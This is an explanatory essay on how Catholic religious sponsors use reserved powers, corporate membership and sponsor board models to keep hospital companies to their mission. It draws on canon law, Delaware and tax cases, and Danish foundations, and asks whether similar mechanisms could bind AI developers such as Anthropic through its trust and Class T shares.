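# Reserved powers: how religious sponsors control hospital companies, and whether the method could hold AI developers to safety commitments

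## What reserved powers are and why religious sponsors use them

A reserved power is the right to make or approve a decision, which a company's governing documents give to someone other than its board of directors. Catholic religious orders in the United States have relied on such powers since the 1960s and 1970s, when they began having laypeople run their hospitals. Today an order may have no sisters working in a hospital but still have the right to choose the hospital's directors, block its sale or stop a change to its stated mission.

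When an organisation founded for a purpose, religious or not, grows into a large business, its managers have to think about revenue, debts and competitors. A religious order, foundation or trust that wants to keep such a business to its purpose (a "mission body", for short) has to work out which decisions it cannot leave to the managers, and it needs a legal way to keep those decisions for itself.

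### The board's default power

A corporation is a legal person separate from its founders. It can own property, sign contracts and outlive them. A board of directors, whose members hospitals often call trustees, acts for the corporation. According to Campbell (1995), *Evolving Sponsorship and Corporate Structures*, the board exercises all of the corporation's power unless the directors delegate some of it to officers and employees, or the governing documents reserve some of it to others. Those documents are the articles of incorporation, which the founders file with the state, and the bylaws, which set out how the corporation operates.

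Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, has the same rule in statute. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs its management "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the certificate of incorporation, which is Delaware's name for the articles. If the certificate provides otherwise, the people it names take over the board's powers and duties to the extent it specifies. Campbell similarly warned sponsors that whoever has the last say on a matter is also legally liable for it. Section 141(a) mentions the certificate but not the bylaws, so the certificate is the safer place for such a provision in Delaware.

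Campbell points out that ordinary shareholders also hold reserved powers and use them whenever they vote. A majority of a Delaware company's shareholders can usually remove a director without giving a reason, and some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*.

Suppose a hospital's board votes to sell a clinic for $20 million. Normally the officers could then sign the sale. But if the hospital's articles reserve approval of every sale above $5 million to a religious order, the board's vote amounts to a recommendation. The officers have no authority to sign until the order's leaders agree, regardless of the price or the size of the board's majority.

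### Members, subsidiaries and sponsors

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders in the usual sense. Corporate members fill that role. California's statute, reproduced by FindLaw, counts anyone as a member if the articles or bylaws give them a vote on the election of directors, the disposal of substantially all the assets, a merger or a dissolution. A member can be a person or another organisation. The corporation may earn more than it spends, but no individual may keep the surplus, and membership carries no claim to profits.

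Campbell insists that members are inside the corporation, and that charts showing them outside it cause confusion. A sister who votes as a member is doing a job set out in the corporation's own documents. Campbell calls it nonsensical to say that she has an inherent conflict of interest merely because her duty to the hospital resembles her duty to her order.

A subsidiary is a corporation that another corporation, its parent, controls. In business, the parent usually controls the subsidiary by owning its shares, while a nonprofit parent is usually the subsidiary's sole corporate member. A large hospital system is typically a parent with many subsidiaries. A religious order's leaders can hold some reserved powers over the parent, and the parent can hold others over each hospital.

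Catholics call the Church body responsible for a hospital's Catholic identity its "sponsor". *Sponsorship in the Catholic Church*, from the Catholic Health Association, the hospitals' national membership body, describes the role as directing and influencing a ministry in the name of the Church. Conlin (2001), in *Sponsorship at the Crossroads*, observes that neither canon law (the law of the Catholic Church) nor civil law has a category of property called sponsorship, and complains that the term has become a catchall. Santos (2023), in *Acquisition and Partnerships Between Secular and Catholic Health Organizations*, notes that sponsors are not necessarily owners either. A sponsor's power in a state court comes from holding a role that state law does recognise, most often that of corporate member.

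Writers inside the Church disagree about how much a sponsor does. Bouchard (2023), in *The Evolution of Sponsorship Models*, holds that a sponsor has no operational or managerial role and that its influence is limited to a short list of reserved powers. Conlin thinks sponsors are always involved in administration to some degree. They disagree partly about what "administration" means, since appointing a chief executive could count as administration or as something above it.

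### From daily presence to a list of powers

In the 1940s and 1950s, Campbell writes, a religious order usually put all its work into one corporation and governed it through the order's own structures. Orders didn't need a list of reserved powers because the sister in charge of a hospital already answered to her order's superiors. As late as 1968, nuns or priests were chief executives of 770 of the country's 796 Catholic hospitals, according to the Bend Bulletin's *At Catholic hospitals, nuns fading from leading roles* (2011).

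Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, arrived in the mid-1960s and helped to push hospitals towards more formal corporate structures. Around the same time, the number of American nuns began a long fall, from 180,000 in 1965 to 56,000 by 2011. Many hospitals became corporations separate from their orders, and laypeople joined them as directors and officers. Campbell dates the ideas of reserved powers and corporate members to this period.

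Canon lawyers disagreed about what the separation meant. In 1968 John McGrath, of the Catholic University of America, argued that a hospital with its own corporation and a mostly lay board no longer belonged to the order under canon law. The order was now its sponsor rather than its owner, a change that Conlin likens to giving up a parent's status for a godparent's. Adam Maida, a canon and civil lawyer who later became a cardinal, replied that restructuring in civil law did not change a hospital's place in the Church. McGrath's view would have let the orders give up control, while Maida's meant that they still had to answer to the Church for hospitals run by other people's boards and needed legal means to do so. The structures that came out of the debate followed Maida's view in practice. They were more complex than before and kept significant control with the traditional sponsors.

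The term "sponsorship" became established in the same years. Bouchard traces it to McGrath's 1968 book and says that Maida and Nicholas Cafardi added it to the title of their own book at the last minute, around 1975, because they wanted a word for a relationship distinct from ownership. In 1978 Mary Concilia Moran, a Sister of Mercy, gave the first systematic treatment of sponsorship, defining it as support of, influence on and responsibility for an institution that furthers the sponsoring group's goals.

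Orders also began to pool their hospitals. The Sisters of Mercy combined their Midwestern hospitals in 1976, and in 1980 eight groups of sisters agreed to form a single system, the Catholic Health Corporation, in Omaha. In 1985 they asked the Church to create one new sponsor to replace their joint arrangement. Nobody had done this before, and it was unclear which Church authority could approve it. A Vatican office sent the petition to the American bishops' conference, and it later came back. In 1991 the Vatican office created the new sponsor as a public juridic person, a body that canon law recognises as acting in the Church's name. From then on a sponsor and its powers could outlast the sisters who had founded the hospitals.

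By 2011, nuns led 8 of 636 Catholic hospitals. By 2024 they led none, KFF Health News reported in *As Nuns Disappear, Many Catholic Hospitals Look More Like Megacorporations*. The article describes SSM Health, a system that goes back to five German nuns who reached St. Louis in 1872 and now has 23 hospitals and more than $10 billion in annual revenue. SSM reports to an ordinary business board and to a second board that makes sure the system follows Church rules. The second board has nine members, most of whom must be Catholic. When the article was published, three were nuns, including the chair.

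### Civil-law tools for Church duties

When Campbell was writing, many orders were discussing whether to exchange control for "influence". For some people, this meant giving up powers and relying on moral persuasion, and Campbell saw a risk that a sponsor who went far enough in this direction would have no influence at all. Campbell judged reserved powers the best way to keep an organisation to its sponsor's values, though enforceable contracts might also work.

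Property is the clearest example of why the orders wanted something firmer than persuasion. Canon law treats an order's leaders as stewards of its property. They must get permission before a major sale or mortgage of Church property, which canon lawyers call alienation. For large transactions (above $3 million when Campbell wrote), the permission must come from the Holy See, the Church's central government in Rome. If a lay board could sell a hospital on its own vote, it might put the leaders in breach of Church law over a deal they had never seen. If the articles reserve such sales to the corporate members, and the order's leaders are those members, the board cannot sell without their approval.

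Campbell explains that reserved powers divide up authority that a corporation has under civil law, and that no canon lists them. Many sponsors wrongly concluded from cases like the one above that canon law dictates the list. Canon law sets out what a steward must achieve, but it does not prescribe how to design an American corporation, or even require that an order's leaders be the corporate members.

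Conlin's account complicates the correction a little, because it finds a plausible basis in particular canons for each of the five powers that sponsors usually keep. These powers cover the corporation's philosophy, its charter and bylaws, its trustees, its real estate, and its merger or dissolution. The two accounts fit together well enough, since canon law can impose a duty while state law provides the tool for meeting it. But the list varies more than a prescribed list would. Conlin notes that the canonist Francis Morrisey counted eight powers where a Catholic Health Association booklet had five, and Bouchard reports that the powers differ from one system to another.

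Sponsors can therefore choose which powers to keep, but they have to write them into the articles and bylaws. A state court judge will look to those documents and may give little weight to a duty that exists only in canon law. Conlin advises that the control be explicit, clear and recognised in civil law.

### How much of American health care this covers

Catholic health care includes more than 600 hospitals and 1,600 long-term care and other facilities across all 50 states, according to the Catholic Health Association's *Facts and Statistics* (2026). More than one in seven American patients is in a Catholic hospital on any given day. The hospital count is approximate, because an undated version of the association's *Facts & Statistics* gives both "more than 600" and "more than 650". Catholic hospitals make up about one in ten of the 6,100 US hospitals of all kinds in the American Hospital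 Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026).

The share is higher among nonprofits. *Mission vs. Margin* (Schulte, Staiger and colleagues, 2025) puts it at almost one-fifth of nonprofit hospitals and reports that the number of Catholic hospitals grew by 28 per cent between 2001 and 2020, while nuns were disappearing from management. Four of the ten largest hospital systems in the country are Catholic. According to a separate KFF Health News analysis, almost 800,000 people have only Catholic or Catholic-affiliated maternity hospitals within an hour's drive.

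All these hospitals are expected to follow the US bishops' *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services*, which forbid abortion and direct sterilisation, among other things. The bishops approved the current, seventh edition in November 2025, and it replaces all earlier ones (USCCB, 2025).

It is harder to say how much else of the sisters' mission has survived their departure. Ruth Hollenbeck, a former insurance executive who negotiated hospital contracts in Missouri, told KFF Health News that the only difference between a Catholic system's contract and a secular one was a paragraph stating that the hospitals would do nothing contrary to the Directives. In the same report, KFF Health News calculated that SSM spent about 5 per cent of its expenses on community benefits such as free care in each year from 2020 to 2022, while nonprofit hospitals reported an average of 15.5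 per cent for 2020. The comparison is rough, because SSM's figure covers all its subsidiaries and the average is for individual hospitals, and SSM says its tax filings understate what it does.

Schulte and colleagues offer better evidence from a study that followed hospitals from 2009 to 2022 and compared those that joined a system with those that stayed independent. After a Catholic system took over, a hospital became about 10 percentage points more likely to offer chaplaincy and 4 points more likely to offer charity care, relative to the independent hospitals. Hospitals cut costs and staff similarly under Catholic and secular owners. Catholic control therefore seems to change some of what a hospital provides, but the study compares types of owner, so it cannot separate the effect of reserved powers from that of training, money or local expectations.

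### Why the question arises for AI developers

Some companies that develop artificial intelligence have a foundation or trust meant to hold the business to a mission. OpenAI has a foundation and Anthropic has a trust. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines as a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Outsiders have little power to enforce that duty, because the directors do not owe it to the public and only stockholders can sue over the balance. Those who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A mission body can get firmer control through a special-class share,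 which carries governance rights, such as electing directors, and little or no claim to profits. Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code allows a certificate to give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and under section 141(k) only holders of that class can vote to remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created stock of this kind, called Class T, and that the trust holds all of it. The trustees can therefore vote on who governs the company, much as a Catholic hospital's corporate members do. The arrangements are designed to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company.

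## Choosing which decisions to reserve

Anthropic's trust holds the right to elect directors through its Class T shares, but a mission body can keep other powers too. Catholic sponsors usually keep several more, which Campbell sorts into powers over documents, people and property. The board keeps any power that the sponsor doesn't reserve, so the sponsor has to work out in advance which decisions could damage the mission and which of those it could realistically review.

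### Documents, people and property

A sponsor's other powers depend on its control of the governing documents. If a hospital's bylaws let a religious order choose the directors but also let the directors amend the bylaws, the directors could vote the order's power away. Sponsors therefore reserve power over changes to the articles of incorporation and the bylaws, and often over changes to the mission statement too. Campbell suggests that a sponsor that wants a short list of reserved powers can put the mission statement in the bylaws, for example as a preamble, so that its power over the bylaws covers both.

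Controlling the documents gives a sponsor little control over a hospital's conduct. A hospital can stop doing much of what its mission statement describes without changing the statement. Mission statements also tend to be vague. A promise to care for the poor doesn't specify how many uninsured patients a hospital should treat this year, and a board that cuts the number may sincerely believe it is keeping the promise.

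Powers over who serves as a director or executive partly fill this gap, because these people make all the decisions that nobody thought to list. Corporate members commonly choose the board, and some also choose key officers and the directors of subsidiaries. In a large system the subsidiaries run the hospitals, so a sponsor that appoints only the parent's directors relies on them to fill the positions below them with suitable people. Campbell writes that how far these powers should go is a policy choice that depends on how much the members trust others to choose well.

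A sponsor that relies on choosing the right directors has a timing problem. It appoints them before it knows what they will decide, and usually removes them after they have decided. If a board closes a maternity ward in March, replacing the directors in June doesn't reopen it. Between appointment and removal, directors use their own judgement and learn about the company mostly from its managers.

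Property powers cover selling or mortgaging major assets and merging or dissolving the company. They protect what is hardest to get back, since a sponsor can't reverse a sale with a vote. Boards commonly keep control of budgets, equipment purchases and cash spending, even when the decisions are significant. This leaves a gap in the sponsor's control, because a company can change what happens inside a hospital without changing who owns it.

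Sponsors also need to name each kind of transaction they want to control. When hospital corporations merge, Campbell explains, the corporation that holds the ministry survives, so no dissolution takes place and nobody distributes its assets. A sponsor that had reserved only dissolution might have no say over a merger. If the company does dissolve, whoever holds the power to distribute its assets can generally give them to another charitable work anywhere. Campbell says a 1977 California case, *Queen of Angels*, does not require the money to stay in the local community, though some people have misread it that way.

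### Alienation and its money limits

Canon law also restricts the alienation of Church property. In the strict sense, alienation means transferring ownership of a Church body's "stable patrimony", the lasting property that supports its work. For a hospital sponsor, that is mainly land and buildings. In *Catholic Health Care and the Diocesan Bishop*, Coughlin (2000) reports that commentators read the term more broadly, to cover any action that affects the Church's rights over its property, including mortgages, leases and mergers. Bankruptcy can count too. According to Catholic News Agency, a Vatican cardinal wrote to the Archbishop of Los Angeles that dioceses need permission to declare bankruptcy if they could lose property worth more than a set amount.

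Even a small sale can be an alienation. According to Campbell, the value of a transaction determines only how high in the Church the request for approval has to go. The limit for going to the Holy See, $3 million in 1995, now depends on which Church body owns the property:

| Owner of the property | The Holy See must approve transactions above |
|---|---|
| Diocese with at least 500,000 Catholics | $7.5 million |
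| Smaller diocese | $3.5 million |
| Other public juridic person under a bishop's authority | $3.5 million |
| Religious order | $5,705,000 in 2013, adjusted yearly |

The first three figures come from the USCCB's *Canon 1292, §1*, a December 2011 decree. It also sets minimums, such as $750,000 for the larger dioceses, and lower Church authorities handle transactions between the minimums and those figures. The figure for religious orders comes from a blog post, *Alienation* (2013), which explains that Rome and the American orders agreed on a base of $5 million in 2003, with allowance for annual adjustments.

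If bylaws set a fixed limit rather than one adjusted for inflation, more routine transactions will cross it as prices rise. The bishops' limits have stayed the same since 2011, so they have become stricter in real terms.

Most of a hospital's business never goes to Rome for approval. An article in Health Progress, the Catholic Health Association's journal, contrasts alienation with administration, whose general purpose is to preserve property. Even "extraordinary" acts of administration, which require formal consent, don't require the Holy See to intervene. A sponsor that does need Rome's permission can sometimes get it before receiving a formal offer.

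Coughlin worries more about cases in which nobody sells anything. A Catholic hospital might join a partnership in which the Church gradually loses all control over several years, while the hospital still calls itself Catholic. Coughlin calls this "virtual alienation" and argues that the local bishop has a duty to guard against it. The argument rests on interpretation, because the Code of Canon Law doesn't define alienation precisely. But the problem is real for a sponsor whose property powers depend on a sale price, because a gradual loss of control has no price. The sponsor would need to reserve decisions about changes of control as well as sales.

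### One sponsor's list

Ten congregations of nuns planned Catholic Health Initiatives, a national hospital system, between 1994 and 1996. Its sponsor was the Catholic Health Care Federation, a public juridic person. The system's *Passing the Flame* (2006) reprints parts of the Federation's statutes as they stood then, including the powers of its members.

The members could "approve the philosophy and mission", amend the bylaws, amend the statutes by a two-thirds majority and end the Federation by a three-quarters majority. They also had the power to "approve any long-term debt", "approve acquisitions of health care facilities" and approve the "purchase, sale, lease or any other transfer of property belonging to the Federation". The last three powers have no dollar threshold, so read literally, even a small lease needed the members' approval, as did the sale of a hospital.

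Rome's list was much shorter. A Vatican office had to approve changes to the Federation's purpose or statutes, its dissolution, and alienations above the American threshold. A large sale therefore needed approval from the members and then from Rome, while a small one needed only the members' approval.

The statutes also made the members responsible for ensuring that the Federation's business followed Church teaching and law. Unlike the approvals, this duty requires the members to find out about problems for themselves. Managers have to ask the members before taking out a loan, but the Federation could drift away from Church teaching without anyone asking them.

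### What a long list costs

A sponsor that must approve every lease and loan in a system of 20 hospitals would receive 480 requests a year if each hospital signed one of each per month. It could study each request and delay the hospitals, or approve them quickly without learning much about them.

Campbell warned against both delay and rubber-stamping. Reserving fewer powers speeds up decisions, and a sponsor that rubber-stamps proposals loses respect, so the paper advised sponsors to keep the powers they can exercise effectively. A careless approval is arguably worse than having no power at all, because whoever has the last say is legally liable, even for a decision they never really examined. Campbell drew on experience with Catholic organisations and gave no figures on how often approvals became automatic, but the arithmetic makes the worry plausible.

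A money threshold is the easiest way to shorten the list. It works well for property, where a larger transaction usually puts more at risk, but badly for services. A $200,000 contract to provide a forbidden procedure matters a great deal to the mission, while a $20 million car park may not matter at all. Sponsors can therefore reserve property decisions by size and service decisions by type.

Reserving too few decisions is also a mistake, and Campbell advised sponsors to look for a middle ground. He also thought that how members and boards work together matters more than anything in the documents. That seems right for ordinary years, but the documents matter most when the two sides disagree.

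### Blocking and initiating

Two sponsors with equally long lists of reserved powers can have very different amounts of control, depending on whether those powers are blocking or initiating. A blocking power lets its holder stop a decision that others propose, while an initiating power lets its holder make something happen without the consent of the board or a partner.

The verbs in the bylaws usually show which kind of power a sponsor has. If the members may "approve" an acquisition, they can only block it, but if they may "amend" the bylaws, they can change them without waiting for a proposal. Bouchard's list of typical reserved powers includes "appointing or confirming" board members and the chief executive, which are quite different powers. A sponsor that appoints can put its own candidate in the job, while one that confirms can only turn candidates down until the board suggests someone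 acceptable.

How much this matters depends on the mission. A sponsor that can block new services can protect a rule against performing abortions, because the rule only requires the hospital to refrain from something. But a commitment to treat the poor requires the hospital to spend money every year and to notice when needs change, and a sponsor cannot use a veto to make it open a clinic.

At a 2012 symposium on whether Catholic hospitals could become for-profit companies, several participants objected to reducing a hospital's Catholic identity to obeying the *Ethical and Religious Directives*. The organisers' introduction to Seton Hall University School of Law's *Is a For-Profit Structure a Viable Alternative for Catholic Health Care Ministry?* (2013) calls this "a moral minimalism". A sponsor that can only veto forbidden services should expect roughly this kind of hospital.

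### Four joint ventures with for-profit partners

American tax law contains unusually detailed analysis of this distinction. A charity that runs a hospital can be exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code if it operates exclusively for charitable purposes. In the 1990s some charities put their hospitals into joint ventures with for-profit chains. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats such a venture's activities as the charity's own, so it had to decide whether the charity still had enough control to keep the venture charitable.

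The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) answered with two hypothetical cases, called Situation 1 and Situation 2. Two real disputes followed. The U.S. Tax Court decided *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* in 1999, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, decided *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* in 2003.

| Venture | Board seats (charity–partner) | What the charity could do alone | Manager | Outcome |
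|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 3–2 | Pass or block major decisions; block changes to the governing documents | Independent company; five years, renewable if both sides agree | Charity keeps its exemption |
| Situation 2 | 3–3 | Block major decisions and changes to the governing documents | Partner's subsidiary; five years, renewable at the subsidiary's choice | Charity loses its exemption |
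| Redlands | 2–2 | Block decisions, though the partner could then go to arbitration | Partner's affiliate; at least 15 years, plus two five-year extensions at the affiliate's choice | Court denies the exemption |
| St. David's | Equal | Block board decisions; remove the chief executive; end the management contract in some circumstances | Partner's subsidiary; until 2050 | Appeals court orders a trial; jury finds for the charity |

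In Situation 1, the charity's three appointees could outvote the partner's two on seven kinds of decision, including budgets, choice of key executives, changes in hospital services and renewal of the management contract. The governing documents also put the duty to benefit the community above any duty to make money for the owners. The IRS concluded that the charity could ensure the venture served charitable purposes.

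The equal board in Situation 2 voted on a shorter list of decisions, which left out changes in services, the purchase or sale of facilities and the renewal of the manager's contract. The documents contained no charitable obligation. The IRS pointed out that the charity couldn't start a programme to meet a new health need unless at least one of the partner's appointees agreed. It also noted that the charity's board members would get most of their information from the venture's chief executive and chief financial officer, who had both previously worked for the partner. The partner's subsidiary could sign any contract that wasn't "unusually large" without asking the board.

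Redlands was a smaller venture, an outpatient surgery centre near a charitable hospital in California. In 1990 the hospital's parent company and a subsidiary of Surgical Care Affiliates, a national for-profit chain, formed a partnership and bought 61 per cent of the centre. The parent then set up a new charity, Redlands Surgical Services, to hold its share. The charity could block decisions, and it turned down several proposals to expand the range of procedures. The U.S. Tax Court accepted this but gave it little weight, because refusing to expand the centre's work gave the charity no control over how the centre did its existing work.

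The management contract was worse for the charity. An affiliate of the chain ran the centre for 6 per cent of gross revenue, which gave it a reason to maximise revenue. The partnership could end the contract for a breach only if a majority of the four managing directors agreed to send notice, so the chain's appointees could protect the affiliate. One man had signed the contract for both sides. Arbitration offered little help, because the arbitrators had no duty to consider charitable goals. The centre gave no free care, and patients on Medi-Cal, California's programme for people with low incomes, accounted for 0.8 per cent of its procedures.

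The court said no single factor decided the case. The factors it listed were the absence of a charitable obligation, the charity's lack of voting control, the long management contract and the competitive advantages the chain gained. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision in 2001. Mondaq's *Appellate Court Rejects Joint Venture Appeal* notes that the case extended the test from ventures containing a charity's whole hospital to a side venture.

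St. David's, a charity in Austin, Texas, had more powers. It put all its hospitals into a partnership with the chain HCA in 1996. The agreement required the manager, an HCA subsidiary called Galen, to run the hospitals for the benefit of the community. St. David's could remove the chief executive without HCA's agreement, and could end Galen's contract if Galen did something likely to endanger the charity's tax exemption. Both are initiating powers, though limited ones. The IRS still decided that St. David's had lost its exemption. The charity paid the tax under protest and sued to get it back, and a trial judge ruled in its favour without a trial.

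The Fifth Circuit overturned that ruling because the facts about control were still in dispute. The judges doubted that several of the powers would work in practice. St. David's could sue if Galen ignored the community, but it was unlikely to do so over every management decision. The chief executive was supposed to report each year on charity care, but apparently nobody prepared a report until after the IRS began its audit. St. David's did not claim to have punished the chief executive for the missing reports.

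St. David's also argued that it could threaten to dissolve the partnership. The agreement seemed to allow dissolution only after a change in the law, and it barred both partners from competing in Austin for two years afterward. HCA had hospitals across the country and could have withstood the ban. St. David's served only Austin and would in effect have ceased to exist, so its threat was weak, and HCA presumably knew that.

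In March 2004 a jury decided that St. David's had kept enough control, and the government didn't pursue an appeal. Losing could have cost the charity nearly $40 million in back taxes, interest and penalties, its chief executive said (*U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case*, 2004). Despite the verdict, observers generally saw the Fifth Circuit's opinion as supporting the IRS's approach, according to Mondaq's *IRS Preserves Right to Appeal St. David's Decision*. LexBlog reports that the IRS has used the same test against another hospital.

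### What the tax test shows about mission control

These cases are good evidence that a charity can hold vetoes and still have little control over daily operations. Judges and tax officials examined the contracts closely and repeatedly asked who managed the hospitals, how the charity would find out what was happening and whether it could replace the manager. A sponsor could usefully ask the same questions when reviewing its own list of reserved powers.

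They are weaker evidence about what happens to a mission afterwards. The Fifth Circuit said it would presume that a venture served the for-profit partner's interests if that partner had control. It didn't measure whether the hospitals behaved differently. It had "no doubt" that the partnership provided important medical services in Austin, and said it would have leaned towards St. David's if the only issue were whether the partnership did any charitable work. A charity also has to prove that it deserves the exemption, so it can lose because the evidence is unclear.

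St. David's had an equal board and a manager from its partner's corporate family, much like the charities in Situation 2 and Redlands, yet it won at trial. Its extra powers or its record of charity care may have persuaded the jury, but a verdict without stated reasons doesn't show which.

Finally, "charitable" has a broad meaning in tax law. A hospital qualifies by serving its community, whether or not it follows Catholic teaching. A charity could hold every seat on the board and perform sterilisations without losing its exemption. The test also concerns a charity's control over a joint venture, while a religious order often needs to control the charity itself.

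### Four proposals at an invented hospital

Suppose a religious order is the sole corporate member of a company called Lakeside Hospital. The order appoints and removes the directors. Lakeside needs the order's approval to change its articles or bylaws, appoint a new chief executive, merge, dissolve, or make any sale or mortgage above $5 million. The bylaws require Lakeside to follow the Directives. The board decides everything else, including the budget.

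One year the board proposes to sell a clinic for $12 million, replace the chief executive, cut a free dental programme that costs $2 million a year, and start offering tubal ligations, a form of sterilisation that the Directives forbid.

The clinic is the easy case because its price is above $5 million, so the board can't sell it without the order's approval. If canon law counts the clinic as part of the order's stable patrimony, the order's leaders would probably need Rome's permission as well. The board might still try to avoid the rule with a 50-year lease or three separate sales at $4 million each. The order's lawyers should have covered long leases and linked sales when they wrote the bylaws.

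The order has only partial control over the chief executive. The board can dismiss the current one without the order's approval, because the order reserved only the power to approve appointments. The order can then reject any successor it distrusts, but it can't directly appoint its own candidate. It can replace the directors with people who will make the appointment it wants, but that is drastic and may cause more disruption than a mediocre chief executive would.

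The order can block tubal ligations at Lakeside only because of the sentence about the Directives in the bylaws. Hermann's *Religious Identity and the Health Care Market* explains that a hospital's board normally has the final word on which treatments the hospital offers. At Lakeside, the board would first have to amend the bylaws, and the order can refuse the amendment. Without that sentence, none of the order's approval powers would apply, because surgeons could perform the operation in an existing theatre without anyone selling property or changing a document. Even with the sentence, the order would have to notice if surgeons started performing the operation without an amendment.

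The board can make the dental cut without the order's approval, because it is setting a budget, which is its job, and not selling anything, changing the bylaws or appointing anyone. The mission statement may well mention care for the poor, but Lakeside can say that it still cares for them in its emergency room. The order could remove the directors, but the dentists may have found other jobs by the time new directors take office.

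One answer would be for the order to reserve approval of the whole budget, but it would then have to review all of Lakeside's spending each year and accept some responsibility for it. If it rejected a budget, it would still have no power to write a better one.

A narrower fix is for the bylaws to require Lakeside to spend at least $2 million a year on free dental care unless the order agrees to less. The board would then need the order's approval to cut the programme below that minimum, just as it does to sell the clinic. The order could protect an existing commitment with this veto, provided it checked the spending and raised the minimum as prices rose. The clause wouldn't help if the town suddenly needed an addiction clinic. For that, the order would have to appoint directors who wanted to open one.

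## Choosing who will hold the powers

Every reserved power at Lakeside belongs to the leaders of a religious order. They can reject a bad chief executive or protect the dental programme only if there are enough of them and they know the business well enough to argue with the board. Many American orders no longer have the people to do this, so they have had to find someone else to hold their powers.

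### Orders, lay sponsors and self-perpetuating boards

An order's leaders bring years of preparation for religious life and their order's long experience of working with bishops, advantages that are hard to replace. But Bouchard finds that only a few health systems still have a traditional sponsor of this kind. Orders can sponsor a system together, though this sometimes causes friction. Health Progress reported that in 2001 the leaders of seven California hospitals asked to leave one such system, Catholic Healthcare West, and form their own under their former sponsor, the Daughters of Charity.

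Most Catholic health systems have moved to a public juridic person like the one created in 1991. A public juridic person that sponsors hospitals and similar institutions is called a ministerial juridic person, and laypeople can be members. *Ministry ponders practical, theological implications of lay sponsorship model* (Minda, 2019) reported that nearly 75 per cent of Catholic health care organisations had this structure, including eight of the ten largest systems.

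The founding orders may keep the right to appoint and remove the new body's members, which works for as long as the orders survive. Otherwise the members can choose their own successors, which makes the body a self-perpetuating board. Such a board can continue after the orders die out, and a chief executive can't replace its members with people more favorable to management. But nobody else can easily replace them either, even if they stop caring about the mission.

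Boards like this control some of Denmark's largest companies. A Danish founder can leave a company to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit body that holds a controlling stake in a business. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, explain that the foundation's directors usually elect their own successors and that no outsider can remove them. The brewer Carlsberg is an exception, because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its foundation's whole board. An outside appointer can correct a board that strays from its purpose, provided the appointer monitors the board.

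### Distinct, hybrid and mirror sponsors

The founders of a ministerial juridic person also have to decide how many of its members should sit on the company's board. The Catholic Health Association describes three models. In the distinct model, no member of the sponsor sits on the board. In the hybrid model, every member of the sponsor sits on the board alongside other directors. In the mirror model, the sponsor and the board are the same people.

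Suppose an 11-member board spends six months negotiating the sale of a rural hospital and then approves it eight to three. The sponsor must also approve the sale, by a majority of its members.

The members of a distinct sponsor took no part in the negotiations, so they can refuse the sale without admitting a mistake. Ascension and Hospital Sisters Health System have sponsors of this kind. But the members have six months to catch up on, and they learn about the sale mostly from the people who want it. Bouchard warns that the board may see their objections as interference. If they always defer to the board, their approval only adds delay.

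With a hybrid sponsor, the result depends on how its members voted as directors. Suppose the sponsor has five members, and three of them cast the three votes against the sale. The board approves the sale, but the sponsor then blocks it by three votes to two. SSM Health and Franciscan Missionaries of Our Lady Health in Louisiana both have hybrid sponsors. The members of a hybrid sponsor hear the arguments first-hand and can object before the deal is finished. But their fellow directors may resent losing to people they have just outvoted. And if three of the five had helped to negotiate the sale, the sponsor would probably approve it for the same reasons as the board.

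With a mirror sponsor, the same 11 people vote again, and unless someone changes their mind, the sale passes by eight to three. CommonSpirit Health, Mercy and Trinity Health, which are among the biggest Catholic systems, all have mirror boards. This arrangement saves the work of briefing and persuading a second group, but the sponsor's veto no longer protects the mission from a majority of the board. Bouchard describes the danger more mildly, saying that one role may "just collapse into the other".

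### Should the same people sit on both bodies?

People who sit on both bodies know the business and hear about a plan while it is still easy to change. An outsider who receives a finished proposal can usually only accept or reject it.

Directors who serve as sponsors also have to judge their own proposals. A director who has recruited the chief executive, argued for a new strategy and defended it to angry staff may then have to decide, as a sponsor, whether that strategy betrays the mission. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a board at some distance from daily management may suffer less from overconfidence, confirmation bias and groupthink. These errors don't require bad faith, so choosing honest people won't prevent them.

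Trinity Health tried having different people on the two bodies and gave it up. Dreher and Werthman (2017), both members of its mirror board, defend the change in *Sponsors and Board Share Canonical, Civil Missions*. The founding orders reviewed the old structure in 2008 and 2009 because work was being duplicated and the sponsor took part unevenly in governing the company. Lay directors had also relied on the sisters as the board's moral voice, and few of them thought they could do the sisters' work themselves. They had to take on that work once every director was also a sponsor. One vice chair describes imagining a discussion without the sisters and trying to respond as they would have.

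Dreher and Werthman also argue that a mirror board brings the mission into every decision, including pay, investments and staffing, not only the few covered by reserved powers. This is a good argument because it addresses the main weakness of a separate sponsor. A mirror sponsor in effect gives up its blocking powers for the board's much wider powers to initiate action. Lakeside's order couldn't use a veto to open an addiction clinic, but if its leaders were the board, they could open one by an ordinary vote.

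The trade makes sense for a sponsor that mostly fears neglect, such as a slow decline in care for the poor. It makes less sense if the sponsor fears its board will be tempted to break a rule, because then it needs someone outside the board to say no. Trinity keeps separate bylaws, chairs and agendas for the two bodies, which should at least remind members which job they are doing. But the arrangement doesn't add anyone with a different view, so it depends almost entirely on choosing the right people.

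The evidence from Trinity is mostly testimony from its own leaders. Dreher and Werthman, for example, cite millions of dollars for partnerships in struggling communities, but they don't compare Trinity with systems that kept a separate sponsor. Bouchard, who oversaw sponsorship at the Catholic Health Association, told Minda in 2019, "We don't yet know what's best."

### Board overlap in Danish companies

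The best figures on overlap come from Denmark, where Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. They measured return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns. Companies averaged 6.4 per cent if no more than two of their directors sat on the foundation's board, and 3.8 per cent if more did.

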